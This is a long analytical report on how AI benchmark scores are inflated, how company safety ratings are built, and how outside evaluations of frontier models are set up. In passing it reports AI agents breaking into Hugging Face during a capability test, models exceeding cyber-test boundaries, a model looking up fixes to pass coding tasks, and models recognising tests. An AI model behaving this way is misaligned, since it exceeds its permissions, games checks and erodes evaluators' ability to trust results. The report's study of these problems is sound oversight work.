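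In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about 2 million of these votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected a sample of match-ups to identify models that developers were testing under false names. Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the Arena's separate ranking for images. Google tested ten. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped. Several of the researchers, including the lead authors, work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had complained to the Arena about how rarely its model appeared.

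A developer gains from publishing only the highest score among several variants, even if all the variants are equally good. Each score is the model's true level plus a random error, because different voters see each variant. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the highest of 27 scores is on average 2.0σ above the true level. Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, calculates a gain of about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes, which implies a σ of about 5 points. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice and got scores of 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a σ of about 11 points if those are 95% margins.

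| Variants tested | Average gain from luck | If σ is 5 points | If σ is 11 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 4 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.0σ | 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 11 | 25 |

A model with a 22-point lead over another wins only about 53% of the votes between them. The lead still matters because the leaderboard is crowded. Four other models ranked between the two identical copies.

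Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation in which testing ten variants produced a gain of about 100 points. Arena reasonably objects that they chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. Ten variants yield 100 points only if the standard deviation is about 65 points, far more than voting noise could explain. A spread that large would have to come from real differences between the variants, so the winner would actually be better at pleasing Arena's users. Arena considers it a useful service to help developers find that variant.

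The two sides also disagree about fairness. Arena says its testing policy has been public since March 2024, that any developer may test variants if there is capacity, and that it helped Cohere evaluate nine unreleased models in 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs and learned of the practice only by asking. Even if the policy is formally open to everyone, it favours companies that know about it and have many variants to test.

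Arena's strongest reply is that the gain from luck disappears as new votes come in, though this happens gradually if old votes still count. A variant that gained 10 points by luck in its first 3,000 votes would still have roughly 6 after 2,000 more. Arena planned to stop marking a score as provisional after those 2,000 votes if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once. Ranking the released model on new votes alone would remove the whole gain immediately.

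Testing private variants also gives developers more data. When Cohere's researchers went from one variant to three, their share of the Arena's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, training a model with a large share of Arena data raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena responds that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge. The result shows that training on Arena data helps a model answer similar questions, but not how much it would change the model's live ranking.

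The Llama 4 model that Meta entered in the Arena was a version customised for conversation, not the one it released. *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks* quotes a statement from the Arena's operators that Meta should have made this clearer. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model* reports that the operators changed their rules and tested the released version, which came 32nd according to *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks*. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted that results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A sharp fall when someone tests the public version is the clearest sign of this kind of selection.

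### Choosing a flattering test setup

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on unpublished games with the benchmark's standard harness, which keeps only the notes that the model chooses to write down. Astra scored 99.9% on the same games with the "Provider Adapter" harness, which uses features that OpenAI built for its models to also preserve private reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

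| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness affected Astra's score far more than the amount of reasoning did. With the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best standard result.

OpenAI had argued for such a change before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of a long game. Fixing both problems raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. ChatGPT uses the same settings, so the higher figure is a better guide to what customers get. ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing companies.

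The misleading comparison was between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored with the standard harness. It spread widely, and TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage used it. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still about eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's score. When a developer's figure is much higher than one from a common setup, readers should check the harness, tools and effort level behind each.

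In tests of dangerous capabilities, by contrast, developers have an incentive to score low, because a low score can spare them expensive safeguards. A weak test setup therefore works in their favor. If ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous skill and the threshold were 80%, Astra would have scored below it with the standard harness and well above it with the adapter. Readers of a system card can check whether the harness used in these tests was at least as good as the one used for the advertised scores.

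### Reporting only favourable benchmarks

Two equally good models tested on 20 benchmarks might each score higher on ten by chance. Each developer could then publish only the ten results that favor its own model, and every number would be accurate. A sign of this selection is a list of benchmarks that changes from one release to the next or leaves out a test most rivals report.

A developer can also have an innocent reason for leaving out a score. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came without results for MMLU and MATH-500, two older tests of knowledge and mathematics. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the strongest models score near the maximum on these tests, though a developer may also omit a benchmark because of cost or strategy. Outside testers can run the missing test to find out whether the model does badly on it.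 *GardenBench* (2026) notes that such testers have sometimes found lower scores than the model's creator reported.

There is some evidence against widespread distortion. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) made two estimates of models' abilities, one from nine benchmarks that frontier developers had reported at least once and one from ten that they had not. If developers trained for the reported benchmarks or published results selectively, their models should look stronger on those benchmarks. The difference was not statistically significant. With only 19 benchmarks, the comparison could easily miss a modest effect, and an average over many models cannot rule out inflation in any single release. Still, the result makes very large industry-wide inflation less likely.

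### What carries over to safety benchmarks

There is little direct evidence that developers have gamed safety benchmarks. The closest result is in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), where the filter model Qwen3Guard-8B correctly handled 91.0% of public benchmark prompts but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. This gap is consistent with training on the public prompts, but the new prompts were also less openly harmful, so they were probably harder. The result is also not evidence of the developer's intent.

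The evidence may be thin partly because little has depended on these scores. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. Those working in industry based their own safety decisions on attempts to break the model, usage logs and user feedback, not on published benchmarks. One participant thought companies often promoted safety benchmarks for publicity. Five interviews are too few to represent the industry, but a developer gains little by faking a score that nobody acts on. That would change if insurers or regulators began to require a certain score.

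All four methods would work on a safety benchmark. A chatbot trained on the test prompts would learn to refuse them, but might still comply if they were reworded. A developer could switch on an output filter for the test and leave it out of the product, or publish only the scores for hazards on which its model did well.

Reporting only the best of several variants distorts scores more on short tests. If 27 variants each give a harmful answer 10% of the time, the best-scoring variant on a 100-prompt test would give four or five harmful answers on average, so the developer could report less than half the true rate. With 12,000 prompts, the number in an official AILuminate run, the best-scoring variant would still have a rate of about 9.5%. These figures assume that errors are independent, but they give good reason to distrust small differences on short tests.

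### Which remedies work

Secret questions, such as AILuminate's, can still leak when they pass through a developer's own servers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite designed so that Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. The participants published the method but no score. An earlier demonstration with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used the old model GPT-2 and five rows of harmless data, so the technique has yet to be proven on a full test of a frontier model. Secrecy also makes faulty questions harder to find, because auditors need to read the tests, as OpenAI could when it audited SWE-bench.

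When a benchmark's owner or another outsider runs the test, developers can no longer choose the setup. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the nonprofit research centre CAIS, reports results for many models under one documented setup, which CAIS checked by reproducing OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4. Using the same setup makes the scores comparable, but it does not fix broken tasks. ARC Prize now publishes clearly labelled results from both of its harnesses, which is better than using a single score to answer two different questions.

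Limits on submissions are easy to impose and effective. Singh and colleagues suggest allowing at most three private variants at a time, with no option to withdraw a score. Testing three variants instead of 27 would cut the average gain from luck from 2.0 to 0.85 standard deviations. Publishing every score would help even more, because readers could see how many variants were tested to get the best one. The limit has to cover the whole period before a release, or a developer could test three new variants every week.

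Disclosure matters most when a developer pays for the test. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts how OpenAI advertised its model o3 at the end of 2024 with a result on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research institute that built FrontierMath, had not previously made clear that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to much of its material. Access does not prove that OpenAI trained on the problems, and good problems need funding. But readers could not discount the result for a conflict of interest they did not know about. A benchmark's maker should state who paid and who has seen which questions, and keep some questions in reserve, as MLCommons does.

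Every benchmark eventually stops being useful. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), warns that tests meant to stay hard for years now become too easy within months. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the benchmark. The models may also have become good enough to find it easy. Li and colleagues find no agreed rules for when to retire or revise a benchmark, so people keep citing old ones. A replacement needs an audit before anyone relies on it, as SWE-bench Pro showed. The same models also need to take both tests for a period so that old and new scores remain comparable. OpenAI recommends having experts write new tasks privately, which is slow and expensive.

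### How rivals expose inflated scores

Competition also gives companies a reason to check each other. Cohere's researchers had a commercial motive to investigate the Arena, and their work led its operators to promise clearer rules. OpenAI's complaint about ARC-AGI-3 helped its own models look better, but it also showed how much the harness affected scores. In June 2026 Cursor, which sells a coding model, examined how Anthropic's Opus 4.8 got its score on SWE-bench Pro. According to Hyrax (2026), Cursor found that the model had looked up the fix in the project's history or on the web in 63% of its successes. With both sources blocked, its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor also published the result for its own model, whose score fell by a similar amount.

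Policing by rivals works best when a rival can repeat the test on a public product and gains from publishing the result. If a flaw raises everyone's score, no single developer has a reason to complain. Rivals also cannot check tests that a developer ran on unreleased models or on versions without safeguards, and many of the most important safety tests are run on such models.

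## How companies are graded and ranked on safety

Ratings of whole companies cover some things that rivals and benchmarks cannot check, such as whether a developer lets outsiders test a model before release, who can stop a release, and whether employees can safely report a danger. But raters usually have to rely on documents that the company chose to publish.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies and explains its method in detail. The institute still listed it as the current edition in early December.

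### How the AI Safety Index works

The index has 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports, benchmarks such as HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the domains closest to their own field. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain scores. It used the American scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0 and an F 0.

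| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
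| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Risk assessment covers how a company tests its main models. The three leaders describe how they elicit dangerous capabilities, use outside testers, and pay people who report flaws. Reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's tests and hardly anything to assess at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. Those four have not published a safety framework either. Much of the gap between the top and bottom companies therefore comes from whether they have published anything.

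The leading companies got only a C+ for risk assessment. According to the panel, none of the nine companies had run uplift trials with human participants on the graded models, and almost none had an independent review of their safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

The other domains are less closely related to testing. Existential safety covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and no company scored above D+ in it. The current harms domain includes lawsuits over suicides and, for the first time, military work. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* notes that the panel's concern about military contracts is not evidence that military use alone makes a model unsafe. The risk assessment grade is a better guide to how well a company tests its models than the overall grade.

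### Recalculating the top scores

Averaging the published letter grades gives an estimate of each company's overall score. Anthropic's six grades convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55. The same calculation gives 2.10 for OpenAI and 1.95 for Google DeepMind.

All three results are lower than the published scores of 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, because converting scores to letters loses information. The institute gave Anthropic a C+ overall although 2.66 is 0.04 short of a B-, so it rounds down to the next letter. If it rounds domain scores in the same way, a recalculation from letters will come out too low, as it does for all nine companies. Using letters also reverses the order of two companies. Alibaba Cloud gets 0.68 and Z.ai 0.57 from the letters, but Z.ai is 0.01 ahead in the published scores.

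The ranking is more robust at the top. Anthropic's grade is at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, so no weighting of the six domain grades could reverse their order, though some could produce a tie. Counting only risk assessment, for example, would tie all three companies at C+. The Future of Life Institute writes that OpenAI leads in this domain, so its unrounded score must be higher, but by less than 0.4, because a C+ covers scores from 2.3 to just under 2.7.

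The weights do affect how far ahead Anthropic is. Governance and information sharing account for about 60% of its lead over OpenAI in the recalculated scores. Both domains matter, but neither measures how likely a company's tests are to find a dangerous capability.

Small changes in score between editions mean very little. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), published in December, gave OpenAI a C+ with 2.31 points. OpenAI now has a C with 2.28. If four reviewers graded each domain, the overall score would combine 24 grades, and one reviewer lowering one grade by one step (0.3) would reduce the score by about 0.01. Two or three such changes would explain OpenAI's entire drop.

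A company's total score can also stay steady while its grades in individual areas change. Anthropic scored 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), 2.67 in the December 2025 edition and 2.66 in the July 2026 edition. Between the last two editions, its risk assessment grade fell from B to C+, while its grades for current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety and governance rose.

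### What the grades leave out

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that official documents are truthful. It also cannot always tell a company with poor safety practices from one that has good practices but publishes little about them. For example, it doesn't assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose their spending on it.

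The survey fills some gaps, but only five of the nine companies answered it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered in every earlier edition. Answering is one of the indicators, so a company that does not answer loses credit there and may lose more wherever reviewers lack evidence it could have supplied.

The companies' survey answers also need careful reading. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) chose the option saying it had commissioned outside tests before release. In its comment, the company said only that it intended to share the model with certain organisations, which it preferred not to name. A reviewer who looked only at the chosen option would have credited a test that may not have taken place. OpenAI gave a much more useful answer, naming its testers and what each had tested, and disclosing that it has the final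 say over what its system cards include.

Individual reviewers' grades are confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed. A B+ and a D+ average 2.3, the same as two C+ grades, but in the first case the reviewers disagree about whether the company is good or poor, and readers would want to know why. Publishing the range of grades for each domain, without reviewers' names, would show the extent of disagreement.

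The index's evidence also ends before the summer's incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests for dangerous capabilities, so the company's leading position in risk assessment doesn't reflect the break-in. The next edition can cover it, since one indicator looks at major incidents and how companies respond to them.

### Whether other ratings agree

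Two other ratings are narrower. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main AI model, using 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates what companies promise in their safety frameworks. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied 65 weighted criteria to 12 frameworks. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, and the scores below are for the version of Anthropic's policy before the February 2026 rewrite.

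| | AI Safety Index | Transparency Index | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Safety practices in general, as judged by experts | Disclosure about the company's main model | Commitments in the safety framework |
| 1st of the five companies in all three | Anthropic (2.66) | Anthropic | Anthropic (34%) |
| 2nd | OpenAI (2.28) | Google | OpenAI (33%) |
| 3rd | Google DeepMind (2.01) | OpenAI | Meta (21%) |
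| 4th | Meta (1.32) | Meta | Google DeepMind (20%) |
| 5th | xAI (0.65) | xAI (14 of 100) | xAI (16%) |

The three ratings rank the five companies in similar orders. A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlation is 0.9 between the AI Safety Index and each of the other two ratings, and 0.7 between the other two. Two random orders of five companies would reach at least 0.9 only about 4% of the time. But some of the agreement between the Index and SaferAI's rating is to be expected, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the Index's safety frameworks domain, although the institute's own panel did the grading.

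Anthropic is first and xAI last in all three ratings, but the order in between depends on what the rater measures. Meta and Google DeepMind are practically tied, with one percentage point between them. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to Meta's framework committing more explicitly to modelling threats and monitoring models after release, whereas Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

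A high transparency score doesn't guarantee safety. IBM scored 95 in the Transparency Index, the highest score in the index's history, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. Only five of the index's 100 indicators are in the group on a model's risks and how the company tested for them, compared with nine in the group on computing, which includes how much water the company used for training. According to the index, no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, a gap that matters to anyone reading benchmark scores.

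The average score in the Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the two averages are not directly comparable because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the indicators, changed another 36 and added new companies. Some of the decline is real, however. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, though it was still one of the three highest scorers.

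The Transparency Index and SaferAI's ratings are easier to check than the AI Safety Index. Two people separately scored every indicator in the Transparency Index and agreed in 89.4% of cases. SaferAI published its reasoning for each of its 780 scores, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate the total.

### The weakened pledges to pause

The finding that got the most attention in July was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with this finding and suggested that the voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had a lasting alternative.

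The wording of the policies supports this finding best for Anthropic, which replaced a commitment to pause with a more conditional approach. For OpenAI, reviewers cite the clause that lets it adjust its safeguards in response to rivals. That clause weakens the framework, but it concerns the level of protection more than a promise to stop. Stelling and colleagues also found that some frameworks had become weaker without clear justification, and recommended that companies publish a log of changes.

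The panel treats a pause that depends on rivals as clearly worse than an unconditional one, but Anthropic disagrees. The loss of a firm pledge is well documented, but how much danger this adds depends on whether the companies would have kept the pledge and what their rivals would have done.

The grades do not clearly show the retreat. One reviewer thought Anthropic had undermined safety frameworks "across the board", but its grade in that domain rose from C+ to B- between December and July. Meta's rose from D+ to C-, OpenAI's stayed at C+, and only Google DeepMind's fell, from C+ to C. The reviewers also credited Anthropic with a more detailed framework and outside reviews of its risk reports, which may have outweighed the lost pledge. A customer who saw only the letter grade would have thought Anthropic's commitments had become stronger.

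### Better practice or better paperwork

Safety ratings can improve the incentives of companies racing to release models if customers, employees or regulators care about the ratings. But if paperwork raises a grade as much as better testing does, a company under pressure will do the paperwork first.

If a reviewer in the AI Safety Index weights every indicator in a domain equally, going from F to A on uplift trials, one of six indicators for risk assessment, would add 0.11 to a company's overall score. The same improvement on completing the institute's survey, one of ten indicators for information sharing, would add 0.07. Answering the survey's 35 questions would therefore earn the company 60% as much credit as months of experiments with human participants. Reviewers can correct for this with their own weights, but nobody outside the panel knows whether they do.

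SaferAI rates companies higher for writing "we will" than "we may". That is reasonable, because outsiders can hold a company to a firm promise. Firm wording also exposes a company to penalties where the law punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks, as California's now does. But companies may not keep their promises. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework promised to share evaluation results. An earlier draft of the framework contained specific thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version. Grok 4's results in cyber tests were above the draft's thresholds.

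The best evidence that ratings change companies' behaviour concerns disclosure. For the 2024 Transparency Index, 14 companies wrote reports about themselves and published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some set up internal procedures to do this. In 2025, discussions between raters and companies raised scores by an average of 9.7 points, about a quarter of the final average, though some of the increase came from correcting things the raters had missed.

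The effect may not last. Only seven of the 23 companies that Wan and colleagues contacted in 2025 submitted a report, and Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a very high one. If so, a rating puts more pressure on the lowest-ranked companies than on the leaders, whose models are usually the most dangerous.

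There is little evidence that a rating has made a company test its models better. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, written for the Future of Life Institute, counts the survey answers of five leading companies as a gain in transparency, but this is again a change in disclosure. Whistleblowing may be an area where practice changed. In the summer of 2025, only OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, according to Bug's *Ocjene sigurnosti umjetne inteligencije vodećih tvrtki*, a Croatian article about the index. A year later, Anthropic had published one too. The index may have contributed, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did. A rater could test its influence by asking companies which changes they made in response to its recommendations and comparing the dates.

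### The raters' interests and their answers to critics

Mistral, which ranked last, said that the framework did not suit its approach to developing models, which users can download and modify. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replying that it had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey. His reply explains some of the missing evidence but does not answer the objection. Some indicators are harder to meet with open models, such as preventing users from removing safeguards through further training. But developers of open models can still publish a safety framework, as Meta has done. Mistral was also among the three lowest scorers in the Transparency Index, where developers of open models tend to do better than others.

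Chinese companies have a different reason to object, because they follow government rules and standards, while American companies publish voluntary policies. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to help them account for this. The reviewers still criticised Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek for leaving the most extreme risks entirely to the government.

The raters have their own policy positions. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI policy, and on one indicator it gives companies credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company can test its models very carefully and still disagree with that call. The institute takes donations and makes grants, and readers can check its finances page for donors with ties to the companies it grades.

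SaferAI discloses that it helped G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, write its safety framework. SaferAI then ranked that framework third of 12, ahead of Meta's and Google DeepMind's. Someone who had no part in writing the framework should have scored it, although the help may have produced a better document and SaferAI published its reasons for the scores. Kevin Klyman, a lead researcher on the Transparency Index, joined Google in October 2025. Wan et al. state that all scores were final by then and that a colleague independently reviewed his work.

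## How an outside evaluation is set up

Company ratings rely mostly on documents that the graders have to take on trust. An outside evaluator who can test unreleased models, search internal records or question staff can check some of those documents, but only as far as the developer has agreed. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant such access through individually negotiated contracts, and that the public rarely sees the terms. The two sides have to agree on what question the evaluation will address, how much access, time and computing power the evaluator will get, how secrets will be protected, and the evaluator's right to publish. Weak terms on any of these points can keep a serious problem out of the report.

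### The question

An evaluator can check the developer's own tests, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a confirmatory assessment, or run new ones with independent methods, which it calls a robustness assessment.

In 2025, METR reviewed OpenAI's methods for evaluating gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. METR (2025) recommended further checks on ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one. METR also asked OpenAI to train the model on material closer to the test, and OpenAI added biology protocols with planted errors, generated by its o3 model, to the training data. A review like this can improve a test with few resources, but a reviewer who never runs the model has to trust that the developer ran the tests as described.

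OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as confirming, or adding evidence to, claims about critical capabilities and safeguards. This makes the question precise, but it leaves out any danger about which the developer has claimed nothing. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, agreed in November 2026, has four claims to assess:

- Training did not give models a reason to subvert their developer's controls.
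- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

The list is useful because each claim on it could turn out to be false. No result would settle a question like "Is the model safe?"

The question also determines how much of the company's work the evaluator examines. METR's first assessment under the November agreements covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. If a problem had arisen in two of a company's 20 such runs, an evaluator who examined one at random would have a 10% chance of picking an affected run. Examining five would raise the chance of including at least one affected run to 45%. The largest run is a better choice than a random one because it probably produces the most capable model, but finding no problem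 in it would still be weak evidence about the others.

Evaluators also need some freedom to change what they investigate as they work. Within the chosen run, METR can set its own priorities and revise its searches and experiments. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to adjust the scope of the audit too when new issues emerge. Without that right, an evaluator who found signs of a problem in another training run would need the developer's permission to examine it.

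### Access, from the public model to an employee's view

The possible forms of access make a ladder, from what any customer can use to nearly everything an employee can see.

| Access | What the evaluator can find out | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | How the product responds to users | Abilities behind refusals, and every unreleased model |
| Early model | Problems that the developer still has time to fix | Changes between this version and the released one |
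| Version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past its protections | How hard it is to get past them |
| Raw reasoning | Whether the model wrote that it suspected a test or planned to cheat | Suspicions and plans that it did not write down |
| Training records | Which behaviour the developer rewarded, and whether the model trained on the test | Why the developer made its choices |
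| Staff interviews | Reasons for decisions, abandoned tests, private doubts | Whatever staff do not know or do not dare to say |
| Employee-like access | Problems that nobody thought to mention | Anything that the contract excludes or nobody recorded |

An evaluator can have a high level of access without having all the lower levels. When METR (2025) reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic, the company provided internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR had also measured several Claude models, though not specifically for that review.

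In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers of o3 had received both early versions and the final candidates for launch. Testers need both to tell whether a problem they found early has been fixed, is still there or has become worse by release.

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in its final form and in a "railfree" version without safeguards, and could read its raw reasoning. Testing a version without safeguards avoids refusals, but the contract then also has to cover containment. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of a cyber test. The developer and the evaluator should agree in advance who watches the model, who can stop a run and who informs anyone affected.

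Apollo Research (2026) describes reading a model's raw reasoning as a primary method for detecting evaluation awareness. Doing so can greatly change how much evidence a clean result provides. If a model behaves well in all of 200 runs, an evaluator can rule out a misbehaviour rate above about 1.5% with 95% confidence. If the reasoning shows that the model recognised the test in 150 of those runs, only the other 50 are good evidence of how it behaves outside tests, and the limit rises to 5.8%. An evaluator who saw only the final answers would still report 1.5%.

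TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports an argument by John Steidley of the research group Palisade that only someone with the training data and logs can tell whether a developer trained its model to do well on tests of whether it resists being shut down. OpenAI will give Apollo relevant code and data, along with records of the model's reasoning and rewards during training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo can also question intermediate versions of the models. OpenAI may withhold material for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property, but not because the material is unfavourable.

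**Staff interviews.** OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the evaluators must tell OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio. This rule will probably deter employees who want to report a problem quietly. The interviews are therefore a poor way to learn what management would prefer to keep private, though they are useful for explaining technical choices.

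**Employee-like access.** Six METR staff members have had Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools since October. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This access lets evaluators find documents they did not know to ask for. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Excluding architecture could matter if, for example, a new design made a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it was doing.

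### Time and computing power

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the July attack on Hugging Face, but ended up spending six days there over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps in the data and told OpenAI. If the inquiry had ended after two days, the investigators would have written their report from incomplete records.

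Even six days was short for that much material. Three people each reading one transcript a minute for eight hours a day would get through 8,640 in that time. The investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A deadline can therefore lead evaluators to use less reliable methods, which weakens the investigation without leaving an obvious gap in the report.

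An evaluator working shortly before a release may have no time to follow up a doubtful result. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Apollo received one early version of the model on 24 January and another on 26 January. It found no flagrant misalignment, but the model wrote so often about being tested that Apollo thought the results could provide little evidence either way without substantial further experiments. This was an honest conclusion, and Anthropic published it, but a reader who saw only that Apollo had found no flagrant misalignment would have been reassured by a test that was inconclusive.

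Competition makes such short windows likely, but an evaluation that isn't tied to a launch date can run longer. Apollo has four months at OpenAI and Transluce has six weeks.

The contract should also specify how many runs the evaluator can make, because a capped connection may allow too few to rule out a low success rate. Before signing, the evaluator can calculate how many runs the threshold requires and ask for a larger allowance if necessary.

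Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers change models and the software around them. They want every audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold. If a contract provides for one visit and no updates, the developer can keep citing a favorable report after the system it describes has changed.

### Protecting secrets

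To judge a danger, an evaluator may need information that a rival would pay for. For example, a new training method could explain both why a model is so capable and why it hides its mistakes. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worry about evaluators taking such knowledge to competitors. The measures under discussion in October included having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring a person embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

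The restriction on working for two companies at once is reasonable for individuals. Applying it to whole organisations would do harm, because few organisations are qualified and an evaluator who knows several companies can tell which has unusually weak practices. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so separate teams are evidently possible. Observation by company staff is riskier. It protects files well, but employees are unlikely to criticise a manager's decision in front of a company observer.

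Brundage and colleagues suggest narrower measures. The developer could show its most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly, but this needs care because the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found their own AI assistants unreliable.

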